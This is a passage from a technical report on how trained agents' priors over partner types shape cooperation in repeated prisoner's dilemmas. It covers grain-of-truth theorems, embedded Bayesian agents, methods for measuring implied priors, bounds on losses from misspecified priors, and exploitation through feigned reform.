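The equilibrium may still be mutual defection. For example, a prior might have only two types, always defect and grim trigger, with a discount factor of 0.99, so that each round counts 1% less than the one before. If p is the probability of grim trigger, opening with cooperation is worth 101p − 1 and always defecting is worth 2p, so cooperation is better when p is above 1/99, or about 1%. An agent that opens with cooperation and defects for good once its partner defects is playing grim trigger, so the best reply is one of the two types in the prior, whatever p is.

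Two agents that both start with p at 2% play grim trigger and cooperate forever, while two that both start at 0.5% always defect. In both cases, each agent's prior contains a grain of truth and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

The theorem also guarantees accurate predictions only about what will happen, not about what would have happened if a player had acted differently. Suppose the prior is instead 60% always defect and 40% tit for tat. With discounting, opening with cooperation has the higher expected payoff only if the probability of tit for tat is above 50.5%, so two agents with this prior both defect in round 1. Each then becomes certain that the other always defects, so neither ever cooperates, and all their predictions from round 2 on are correct.

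But each agent would have cooperated from round 2 if the other had opened with cooperation, so either could have gained about 99 points by opening that way. Their strategies are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, although two unconditional defectors would make the same moves and would be in one. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) explains that Kalai and Lehrer's proof makes this kind of substitution by changing the strategies to fit the players' beliefs about situations that never arise.

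### Why such priors are hard to have

A grain of truth can be hard to provide, even though any positive probability on the other player's actual strategy is enough. Each player's strategy is a best reply to its own prior, and may be more complicated than anything in the other player's prior. In the published version of the same paper, Nachbar (1997) shows that in many infinitely repeated games, players who optimize against sufficiently diverse priors will each choose a strategy to which the other gave zero probability.

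One of Nachbar's examples is matching pennies, in which one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose each player's prior contains three strategies: always heads, always tails and a fair coin toss in every round. An optimal reply is to watch the other player's first move and then stick to whichever side beats it, but this strategy isn't in the prior.

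If both players show heads in round 1 and then follow this plan, the player who wants a match stays with heads and the other switches to tails for good. The player who wants a match has now seen heads followed by tails, so only the fair coin remains possible. All moves are equally good against a fair coin, so that player can keep showing heads and lose every round while expecting to break even.

Adding more strategies to the prior doesn't remove the problem. For any deterministic strategy in matching pennies, there is another that beats it in every round. A player can't learn to predict an opponent who uses this second strategy and still consider its own strategy optimal. But the opponent's strategy makes the same choices as the player's with the labels swapped, so a prior that includes the player's strategy and treats all strategies even-handedly, which Nachbar calls neutrality, must also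 include the opponent's. The usual limits on complexity produce neutral lists of strategies, such as all those that remember at most a fixed number of rounds. The best reply then exceeds the limit. If the list contains every strategy that a deterministic computer program can carry out, no such program can carry out the best reply.

A player sometimes can't allow for opponents who reason as it does. In Nachbar's version of Chicken, players who choose differently get 9 and 10 points, and players who choose alike get 0 or 1. A player that doesn't randomize always makes the same choice as an exact copy of itself, so it would always have scored higher with the other choice. Its strategy therefore can't be a best reply to any prior that would let it learn to predict the copy.

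Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because it excludes games in which one action is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does. A very impatient player can always defect, and almost any list of types will include that strategy. Patient players can have a grain of truth too, as with the pool of always defect and grim trigger, but only because the best response to a mix of those two types is itself one of them. If tit for tat replaces grim trigger, an agent that defects first and then cooperates with a tit for tat partner matches neither type in its own prior.

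The same mismatch arises with memory-one partners. An agent that adapts to them tracks the whole episode, so a pool of only memory-one partners contains no agent like it. Weis and colleagues' pool avoids this by including other learners.

Later work disputes how much of an obstacle this is. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the impossibility result. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replies that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy on the list. Under this weaker requirement, Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games.

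### A class that contains its own best replies

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed a class of strategies large enough to contain the Bayes-optimal strategies for priors over the class itself. Two players who share such a prior can then each assign positive probability to the other's strategy.

The construction uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program queries the same oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half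 the time, and there is no contradiction.

The paper shows that even with a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent in an unknown environment may play suboptimally, while agents that use Thompson sampling come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that two Thompson samplers in the prisoner's dilemma need not end up cooperating, because always defecting is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

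*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction to any computable game. Its strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approach them through successive guesses but can never confirm that a guess is final. The 2016 paper describes its solution as purely theoretical, and a finite network trained on a finite pool has no comparable guarantee.

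### Agents that also predict themselves

The self-predicting agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, known as embedded Bayesian agents, have a prior over whole interactions, so their own actions count as evidence about their partner. If w is a hypothesis about how both players will act and b(w) is its current probability, an embedded agent considering action a predicts its partner's move c with probability

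P(c | a, h) = Σ_w b(w) × w(a, c | h) ÷ Σ_w b(w) × w(a | h)

Suppose that with probability q the partner runs the same program as the agent and so makes the same move. Otherwise, the partner cooperates half the time. In a single round, the embedded agent expects q points from cooperating and 1 − q from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above one half. An ordinary Bayesian agent treats its partner's move as independent of its own, so it always expects 1 point more from defecting.

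Treating one's own moves as evidence misled the imitators described earlier, but here it improves predictions if the two agents really are alike. Meulemans and colleagues argue that embedded agents predict better on average when such similarities exist. They also construct a predictor that can reason about worlds containing agents that use the same predictor, which gives embedded agents a grain of truth.

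With a grain of truth, these agents converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. Weis and colleagues define this as an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is a best reply to its own predictive model, and each model is correct about the histories that actually occur but can be wrong about everything else. The two agents with 40% tit for tat in their prior were ordinary Bayesians, but their play from round 2 on has the same structure. Each correctly expected the other to defect but was wrong about how it would respond to cooperation.

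Weis and colleagues use this concept in their appendix to analyse PPI, whose network also predicts the agent's own moves. Training forms a loop in which the models determine the policies, the policies determine the data, and the data determine the next models. At a stable point of this loop, which they call a predictive equilibrium, no agent could predict the current data better by changing its model. They can't guarantee that an exact equilibrium exists, but they prove that two weaker kinds do: one at which small changes to the weights bring no improvement, and one in which agents randomize over their weights.

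If the models at a predictive equilibrium are perfect, the result is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. The argument starts from PPI's rule for choosing actions,

π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) × exp(β × Q(h, a))

where p is the network's prediction of its own action, Q is the total reward it predicts after that action, and β sets how strongly Q affects the choice. A perfect model predicts the agent's actual policy, so p equals π wherever the game actually goes. The exponential factor must then be the same for every action the agent takes, which means that all these actions have the same predicted value.

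The data contain nothing about actions the agent never takes. The proof assigns these actions a prediction of the lowest possible reward forever after, which makes avoiding them optimal.

This shows that some model would justify the agent's policy, but the trained network need not contain that model. The network could predict a high reward after cooperation and still never cooperate, because the product is zero whenever p is zero, whatever Q is. If p is small but positive, progress is slow. Weis and colleagues set β to 0.01, so a predicted gain of 10 points raises the odds of cooperating by only about a tenth. Mutual defection can therefore be a stable point of PPI training even if both agents would respond well to cooperation. The theorem does not predict which stable point training will reach, and Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate in the mixed pool.

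### Two agents from different pools

These equilibrium results concern agents that learn from playing each other. Two agents that trained separately may each be optimal for their own pool and still have wrong priors about each other. The table shows what happens over 100 rounds if both pools contain only always defect and tit for tat.

| Tit for tat in A's pool | Tit for tat in B's pool | First moves | What follows |
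|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Both cooperate | Cooperation until round 99, for 99 points each |
| 40% | 40% | Both defect | Defection throughout, for 0 points each |
| 60% | 40% | A cooperates, B defects | A's prior fails after round 2 |

In the last case, A sees a defection and becomes certain that B always defects, so it defects in round 2. B sees a cooperative move and becomes certain that A plays tit for tat, so it cooperates in round 2 to restore cooperation after its opening defection. A has now seen a defection followed by cooperation, which neither type in its pool would produce. From round 3, A's moves depend on how its network happens to generalize. If A defects again in round 3, B also sees a move that its prior rules out, because tit for tat would have cooperated.

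The two pools contain the same types and differ only in their frequencies. Neither pool contains the agent that the other pool produces.

### Each waits for the other

Two agents can also keep defecting against each other even though each would cooperate if the other cooperated first. Suppose two designers each train an agent on partners that start as unconditional defectors, never make mistakes, and have a 0.1% chance of reforming each round.

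One designer's partners reform openly, by making a cooperative move. The best policy against them is to defect until the partner cooperates, and then cooperate until the last round. A watcher is an agent that follows this policy. The other designer's partners reform silently. The best policy against them is the single trial worked out earlier, in which the agent cooperates in round 49 and defects in round 50 while it sees the reply. A tester is an agent that follows this second policy.

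| Pair | Round 49 | Round 50 | Rounds 51 to 99 | Total for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two watchers | Both defect | Both defect | Both defect | 0 |
| Two testers | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both defect | 1 |
| Tester and watcher | Only the tester cooperates | Only the watcher cooperates | Both cooperate | 50 |

All three pairs defect in rounds 1 to 48 and in round 100. The table assumes that testers carry out their plan even after a move that their pool rules out.

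Each watcher is waiting for a signal that the other will never send. Neither can learn this from the game, because about 91% of the partners in their pool do not reform within 100 rounds, so a watcher should expect to see a hundred defections in a row.

Both testers offer to cooperate in the same round. Each then defects to see how the other responds, sees the other defect too, and concludes that it hasn't reformed. Only the pair with different priors returns to cooperation, because one agent offers to cooperate and the other is ready to reciprocate.

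Two separately trained testers would probably choose different rounds, because a trial in any round from 40 to 59 scores on average less than 0.1 points below one in round 49 against the tester's own pool. But the tester that goes first gets a useful answer only if the other responds to a cooperative move that no partner in its own pool would make, and training did not determine that response.

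## Measuring the implied prior and choosing it deliberately

A designer who never specified a prior can still estimate the agent's implied prior. The agent's weights are frozen and its memory resets between episodes, so the designer can replay the same partner moves as often as necessary and record how the agent responds.

### Reading a prior from predictions

Some agents, such as Weis and colleagues' PPI agents, predict their partner's moves as well as choosing their own. The probability such an agent assigns to a whole history of partner moves is the product of the probabilities it gives each move. In the earlier pool, 50% of partners always defect, 48% play tit for tat, and 2% defect for twenty rounds and then cooperate. The tester makes the agent defect throughout and shows it twenty defections followed by a cooperative move. An agent with this pool as its prior gives the first defection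 a probability of 52%, each of the next nineteen 100%, and the cooperative move 1/26. The product is 2%, which is the third type's share of the pool.

If partners make mistakes, several types can produce the same moves, so the tester has to fit the type weights and the switch rate together. Scripts of n defections followed by m cooperative moves work well for this. The table uses the earlier friendly and hostile partners, which cooperate 90% and 10% of the time. It shows the probability an exact Bayesian would assign to cooperation in the next round after 20 defections followed by m cooperative moves.

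| m | No switching | Switch rate 0.01% | Switch rate 0.1% | Switch rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| 2 | 10% | 11% | 17% | 50% |
| 3 | 10% | 17% | 48% | 81% |
| 4 | 10% | 46% | 81% | 88% |
| 5 | 10% | 80% | 89% | 89% |

Defections alone are almost no help in estimating the switch rate, since every prediction in the first row is 10% or 11%. The four priors can be distinguished by their predictions after cooperative moves.

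To fit the prior, the tester looks for the weights and switch rate that minimise

−Σ_h Σ_c q(c | h) × log p(c | h)

where h runs over the scripted histories, q is the agent's prediction of move c, and p is the prediction of a Bayesian with the candidate prior. The tester then checks the fit on new histories, such as 5 or 60 defections followed by cooperation. With a constant switch rate of 1%, recovery should take about as long in both cases. An agent that has learned to expect reform only in round 20 would fail this check.

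### Inferring a prior from actions

An agent trained with A2C doesn't predict its partner's moves, so the tester has to infer its assumptions from its choices. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) does this for animals and other decision makers by treating them as rational but possibly mistaken, and looking for the assumptions that would make their choices optimal. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) first trained agents to act optimally under a range of assumptions, then searched for the assumptions that best explained the observed behaviour. The method recovered both the rewards and the assumptions of a simulated agent whose true values were known. The designer of a meta-trained agent already knows its rewards, so there is less to infer.

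The number of rounds left can be used to measure the probability of reform implied by an agent's behavior. By the earlier calculation, a trial of cooperation with R rounds left is worthwhile if the probability of reform is above 1/(R − 1). Suppose a long-time defector makes one cooperative move. If the agent responds with a trial when 12 rounds are left but not when 11 are left, it behaves as if the probability of reform were between 9% and 10%. This method works only if the agent keeps track of the round number.

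Very different priors can still produce the same actions. If every partner either always defects or plays tit for tat, an agent that expects 10% of partners to play tit for tat and one that expects 40% both open with defection and then play identically. An agent that never tests a silent defector in a 100-round game could have an implied reform rate anywhere between zero and about 0.04% per round. If an agent does test, the timing gives little information about the rate, because the best round for a single test only moves from 50 to 44 as the reform rate rises from 0.05% to 1%.

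An agent's actions depend on what it could learn as well as on what it believes. The agent that cooperates in round 49 to test its partner assigns reform a probability of only 5%. A tester who inferred from its cooperation that it thought reform likely would overestimate that probability by a factor of ten. Discounting can also mislead a tester. If training weighted each round 5% less than the one before, an agent with 50 rounds left would need a 6% probability of reform to justify a trial, instead of 2%. A tester who overlooked the discounting would underestimate the probability the agent assigns to reform.

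Finally, a fitted prior can differ from the training pool. If no partner in the pool ever reformed but the network happens to answer a cooperative move with cooperation, the fit will still show a positive reform rate. Reading the agent's hidden state doesn't solve these problems because, as earlier experiments showed, a network can store information it doesn't use.

### Eliciting priors from language models

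The most developed published method for language models comes from psychology. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, asked GPT-4 questions in chains. For instance, they gave it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the answer, and asked again. If the model's answers are samples from its posterior, the answers eventually follow its prior, because the prior reproduces itself from one step to the next:

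Σ_h Σ_d p(h) × p(d | h) × p(h′ | d) = Σ_d p(d) × p(h′ | d) = p(h′)

Here h is one answer, d is the information generated from it and h′ is the next answer.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each question. For the question of how strongly a protein and a background cause affect a gene, the chains settled after 7 or 8 steps. They then tested the recovered prior on new judgments by GPT-4, and it did only a little better than a uniform prior. When the protein activated the gene, a Bayesian model had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's judgments using the recovered prior and 0.85 using the uniform prior. When the protein suppressed the gene, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error (0.26 against 0.27).

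The method can also appear to show a prior that the model doesn't have. When Zhu and Griffiths asked about coins, the chains ended up near 0% or 100% heads, as if GPT-4's prior were that coins are completely biased. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, point out that a model with no prior would produce the same result if it just repeated the observed proportion. The proportion of heads would drift at random from one set of ten tosses to the next until a set was all heads or all tails, after which it would stop changing. Of such chains that start with 3 heads out of 10, 30% end at all heads.

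Cui and Yu suggest starting the chains from different values, since a true prior should come out the same regardless of the starting value. GPT-4o mini failed this check on coins, and its results closely matched those of a model that repeats proportions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B passed, but their distributions were not concentrated at the extremes. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4, so its coin result could reflect either a true prior or a tendency to repeat proportions.

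A network that predicts a partner's moves outputs an average over its posterior rather than a sample from it, so a chain can pass the check and still give the wrong prior. Suppose the network's prior makes all cooperation rates equally likely. A chain that shows it ten moves at a time and draws the next ten from its average prediction would settle on the same distribution from every starting point, but that distribution would have a standard deviation of 0.22, while the prior's is 0.29. The tester can avoid this by letting the network generate whole episodes of partner moves, one prediction at a time.

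Asking a language model for its prior would be simpler, but the model may not use the prior it states. *AutoElicit* (2024) proposes checking this by collecting the model's predictions, fitting the parameters of an assumed rule to them by maximum likelihood, and comparing the result with the stated prior. The fit will be poor if the model uses a different kind of rule. Similarly, a prior over a list of partner types will fit poorly if the list leaves out the types the agent has learned to expect.

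### How much a wrong prior can lose

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved a limit on the reward that some Bayesian algorithms lose by starting from the wrong prior. Let H be the number of rounds, B the range of average rewards and ε the total variation distance between the two priors, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. Compared with Thompson sampling from the right prior, Thompson sampling from the wrong one loses at most

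2 × H² × ε × B

The H² arises because each round adds a probability of up to 2ε that the wrong prior leads to a different action, and one different action can affect the reward in every round. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct problems with many more actions than rounds in which the loss is about H²ε/2 for rewards between 0 and 1. This is about 5 points for 100 rounds and priors that differ by 0.1%. They state that nearly the same upper limit holds for problems with hidden states, which include games against partners of unknown type.

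This bound quickly becomes useless as interactions get longer. No algorithm can lose more than H × B, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2H), which is 0.5% for 100 rounds and 0.05% for 1,000.

The theorem covers algorithms whose actions change only slightly when their posterior changes slightly. A Bayes-optimal agent isn't like that, since it can switch from defecting to cooperating when a probability crosses a threshold. But a simpler argument gives it a better bound. Let π* be the best policy for the true prior and π′ the best for the wrong one. Swapping one prior for the other changes any policy's average total by at most ε × H × B. Under the wrong prior, π′ does at least as well as π*, so under the true prior it can fall behind by at most

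2 × ε × H × B

Rewards in the prisoner's dilemma range from −1 to 2, so B is 3. Suppose the true pool contains 2% reforming partners, as above, and the agent's prior counts them as tit for tat. Over 100 rounds, the bound for Thompson sampling is 1,200 points, four times the largest possible loss, while the bound for the Bayes-optimal agent is 12 points. An agent that ignores reform completely loses about 1.6 points on average, but it loses 78 with each reforming partner. Both bounds limit only the average loss, so neither ensures that the agent will cooperate with a rare type.

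Simchowitz and colleagues note that for very long interactions, it should be enough for the prior to give the truth some probability. This may not be enough with partners, because a partner playing grim trigger never forgives an early mistake, and if a partner reforms without showing it, the agent can find out only by testing it.

One of their experiments shows how a prior affects what an agent tries to find out. It used a machine with 20 levers and 16 possible payout patterns, four of which had 90% of the prior probability. Four levers never paid much but helped identify the pattern. An algorithm that looked one step ahead and had the right prior almost always started with the lever that best separated the four common patterns. With a uniform prior, it chose each of the four informative levers equally often. Thompson sampling never pulled any of them, even with the right prior.

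### Matching the prior to deployment

The obvious choice is a prior that matches the partners the agent will meet. Simchowitz and colleagues' method explores for a number of episodes, estimates the prior from the results and then uses it. They tested it on a six-lever machine with ten pulls per episode, where the payouts of some levers were strongly correlated. After 5,000 episodes of random exploration, the algorithm did about as well as one that had the true prior from the start. A version that learned only the levers' average payouts, not their correlations, levelled off at a lower reward. The equivalent for partners is to learn how a partner's response to cooperation relates to its response to defection, as well as how often partners cooperate.

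The main drawback is the amount of data needed. In their examples, halving the error in the estimated prior takes about four times as many episodes. Partners who reform openly are fairly easy to count. In 200 recorded episodes of 100 rounds, each with a partner who starts as a defector, a designer would expect about 4 reforms at a rate of 0.02% per round and 19 at 0.1%. But if the recorded agents always defected, the data won't show silent reforms. To estimate how common these are, the designer has to make some agents cooperate with apparent defectors, losing a point each time the partner hasn't changed. A matched prior also becomes outdated if the population of partners changes.

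Albrecht and colleagues found in experiments that the choice of prior over types can matter, though they note that a uniform prior is tempting when there is no data. Some of the automatic methods they tested for setting a prior come with a bound on the expected loss, but Albrecht and colleagues warn that the bound may be wrong because it is based on a simplified version of the planner's reasoning.

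### Preparing for the worst mixture

A designer who doesn't trust any estimate can train for the worst case. The method of Villin and colleagues alternates between improving the policy for the current mixture of partners and shifting that mixture towards the partners with which the policy scores lowest or has the highest regret.

The agents played a three-round prisoner's dilemma against nine hand-coded partners and against copies of themselves. In each round, each player gets 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The table gives results for 512 new partners similar to the nine in training.

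| Mixture used in training | Average score | Lowest score | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for score | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Worst case for regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Equal weights | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |

The agent trained for the worst score mostly defects, which secures it 3 points, the same as three rounds of mutual defection. Villin and colleagues explain that the worst mixture of partners concentrated on the unconditional defector, so the agent stopped meeting cooperative partners in training and never learned how to respond to them. Such an agent would also have no trained response to a reformed partner.

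Minimising the worst regret leads to the opposite behaviour. In the silent-reform problem with 50 rounds left, an agent that tries cooperating has a regret of 1 point whether or not its partner has reformed. An agent that doesn't try has a regret of 0 if the partner is unchanged and 49 if it has reformed. An agent that minimises its worst regret therefore always tries, however rare reform is, and loses up to a point per episode in populations where almost nobody reforms. Training for regret also takes more computation, because the designer has to estimate the best possible score with every partner.

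In Villin and colleagues' cooking game, where the players share a goal, training for the worst score worked best. On the scenarios from a public benchmark, it averaged 274 points, against 172 for training with equal weights, and its lowest score was 225, against 106. But it also scored higher on the equally weighted average over the training partners (267 against 210), which training with equal weights should maximise, so the equal-weights agents had evidently not reached their optimum. Villin and colleagues suspect that the shifting mixture of partners made learning easier by acting like a curriculum, so not all of the advantage comes from a better prior.

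They also prove a guarantee for unfamiliar partners. If every real partner's action probabilities are within ε of some training partner's, the lowest score falls by less than ε × T² × r / 2, where T is the number of rounds and r is the largest reward. In their three-round test, with ε at 0.5 and r at 5, the bound on the drop is 11.25 points, from a score of 3. The actual drop was zero, so the guarantee is far too loose to be useful here.

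### Training agents to notice ambiguity

A Bayes-optimal agent treats an unfamiliar partner as one of the types it knows. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, distinguish risk, where the agent knows the probabilities, from ambiguity, where it doesn't. Bayes-optimal agents ignore this difference. One alternative is to give the agent a set Δ of several priors and have it value each action by the least favourable one:

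Q(a) = min over P in Δ of Σ_θ P(θ) × E[ reward | a, θ ]

To get this kind of behaviour from meta-training, Grau-Moya and colleagues use an ensemble of agents to play the role of Δ. The members tend to disagree in new situations. The agent being trained sees their outputs and learns from experience how to act when they conflict. Grau-Moya and colleagues report that agents trained this way became sensitive to ambiguity in basic decision problems.

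Disagreement among the ensemble's members could reveal a partner that fits no type in the pool, which the posterior alone can't do. This requires several extra networks and training that includes enough unfamiliar situations to learn from. But members trained on the same pool could all generalise in the same wrong way, and then they would not disagree.

Caution about ambiguity can also prevent renewed cooperation. Suppose the priors in Δ put the probability that a silent partner has reformed between 1% and 5%. With 50 rounds left, the expected gain from a trial is then between −0.5 and +1.5 points. The pessimistic rule uses the lowest value, −0.5, so the agent keeps defecting. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that learning normally makes the priors in Δ agree, after which the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. But while this agent defects, it learns nothing about whether its partner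 has reformed, so its pessimism may last for the whole game.

They also describe a fallback policy that the agent uses when there is too much ambiguity, whatever the individual priors predict. In their example, the agent freezes. For a repeated dilemma, a designer could instead choose a single cooperative move as the fallback.

### Writing the prior down

An agent can also carry its prior in a form that anyone can read. The Bayesian Reciprocator, which Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), designed as a model of human cooperation, is one example. It starts with a 50% probability that another player is a Bayesian Reciprocator too, and divides the rest equally among the other types on its list, such as selfish and altruistic players. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, allowing for mistakes. In a two-player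 game, it then chooses the action that maximises

own payoff + b × other player's payoff

where b is its current belief that the other player is of its own type.

In this report's prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates always loses 1 point and gives its partner 2, so the Bayesian Reciprocator cooperates if b is above one half. It would be indifferent in the first round, when b is exactly one half. In one of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' games, a player can give up 1 point to give the other player 3, so the threshold is one third and the agent starts by giving.

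Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran simulations in which successful strategies spread through a population. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common strategy under nearly all the conditions tested, competing with strategies that included tit for tat, always defect and an extortion strategy. Simpler cooperative strategies collapsed once players made mistakes in more than 10% of rounds, while the Bayesian Reciprocator survived error rates two to three times as high. Changing the initial 50% had little effect on the results.

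Someone has to write out the types, and large groups can require a lot of computation. If every player sees different events, the agent may need to track beliefs for up to 2ᴺ groups of observers among N players. The Bayesian Reciprocator also doesn't maximise its own payoff, and it chooses one action at a time without planning actions to help it learn.

The published update has no switch rate, so the Bayesian Reciprocator treats other players' types as permanent. It recognises that a player may withhold cooperation for a good reason. If Bob refuses to help Alice and she then refuses to help him, he doesn't take her refusal as clear evidence that she is selfish. But two players who have stopped trusting each other therefore learn little from further refusals, since a selfish player and a disappointed reciprocator would both refuse. A designer could add a switch rate with one extra line in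 the update. Unlike a meta-trained agent's implied rate, it would be a number that others could inspect and dispute.

### Feigned reform

A prior that assigns a high probability to reform gives other players a reason to fake reform. A player can adopt the Bayesian Reciprocator's behaviour for a few rounds and then drop it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can imitate this behaviour without adopting it, and that a few defections reveal a player who only looks cooperative, but neither point rules out adopting it temporarily.

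Suppose an agent starts cooperating after its partner cooperates m times in a row and stops after its partner defects k times in a row. An exploiter can cooperate for m rounds while the agent still defects, then defect for k rounds while the agent cooperates, and repeat this cycle indefinitely. In each cycle, the exploiter earns 2k − m points and the agent earns 2m − k.

| Cooperative moves required (m) | Defections tolerated (k) | Exploiter's points per round | Agent's points per round |
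|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Honest cooperation earns 1 point per round, so the cycle beats it only if k is more than twice m. Under the same condition, the agent does worse than if it had never stopped defecting. An agent can therefore forgive quickly without inviting exploitation if it also withdraws trust quickly. A prior that makes reform likely and relapse very unlikely invites exploitation, because the agent attributes several defections to mistakes.

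Testing a silent partner carries the same danger. An exploiter can answer the agent's trial with one cooperative move and then defect. A real tit for tat partner would also defect in that next round, copying the defection the agent made while waiting for the reply, so the agent notices the deception only a round later. The agent loses 1 point in total, no more than it would against a defector that ignores the trial. But if the agent then starts over, the exploiter can repeat this every four rounds, as in the third row of the table. Over 100 rounds, the exploiter would earn 125 points and the agent would lose 25.

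A constant switch rate leaves an agent open to partners that repeatedly feign reform, because it forgets earlier betrayals as quickly as any other defections. With a switch rate of zero, it would remember them all but be slow to accept a real reform. The designer can avoid this tradeoff by including in the pool both partners that feign reform repeatedly and partners that reform once and stay reformed. An agent with this prior can treat a relapse as evidence about which kind of partner it has. If it stops offering trials after two fail, it loses at most 2 points to a feigning partner but still gains 48 from one that has really reformed with 50 rounds left.
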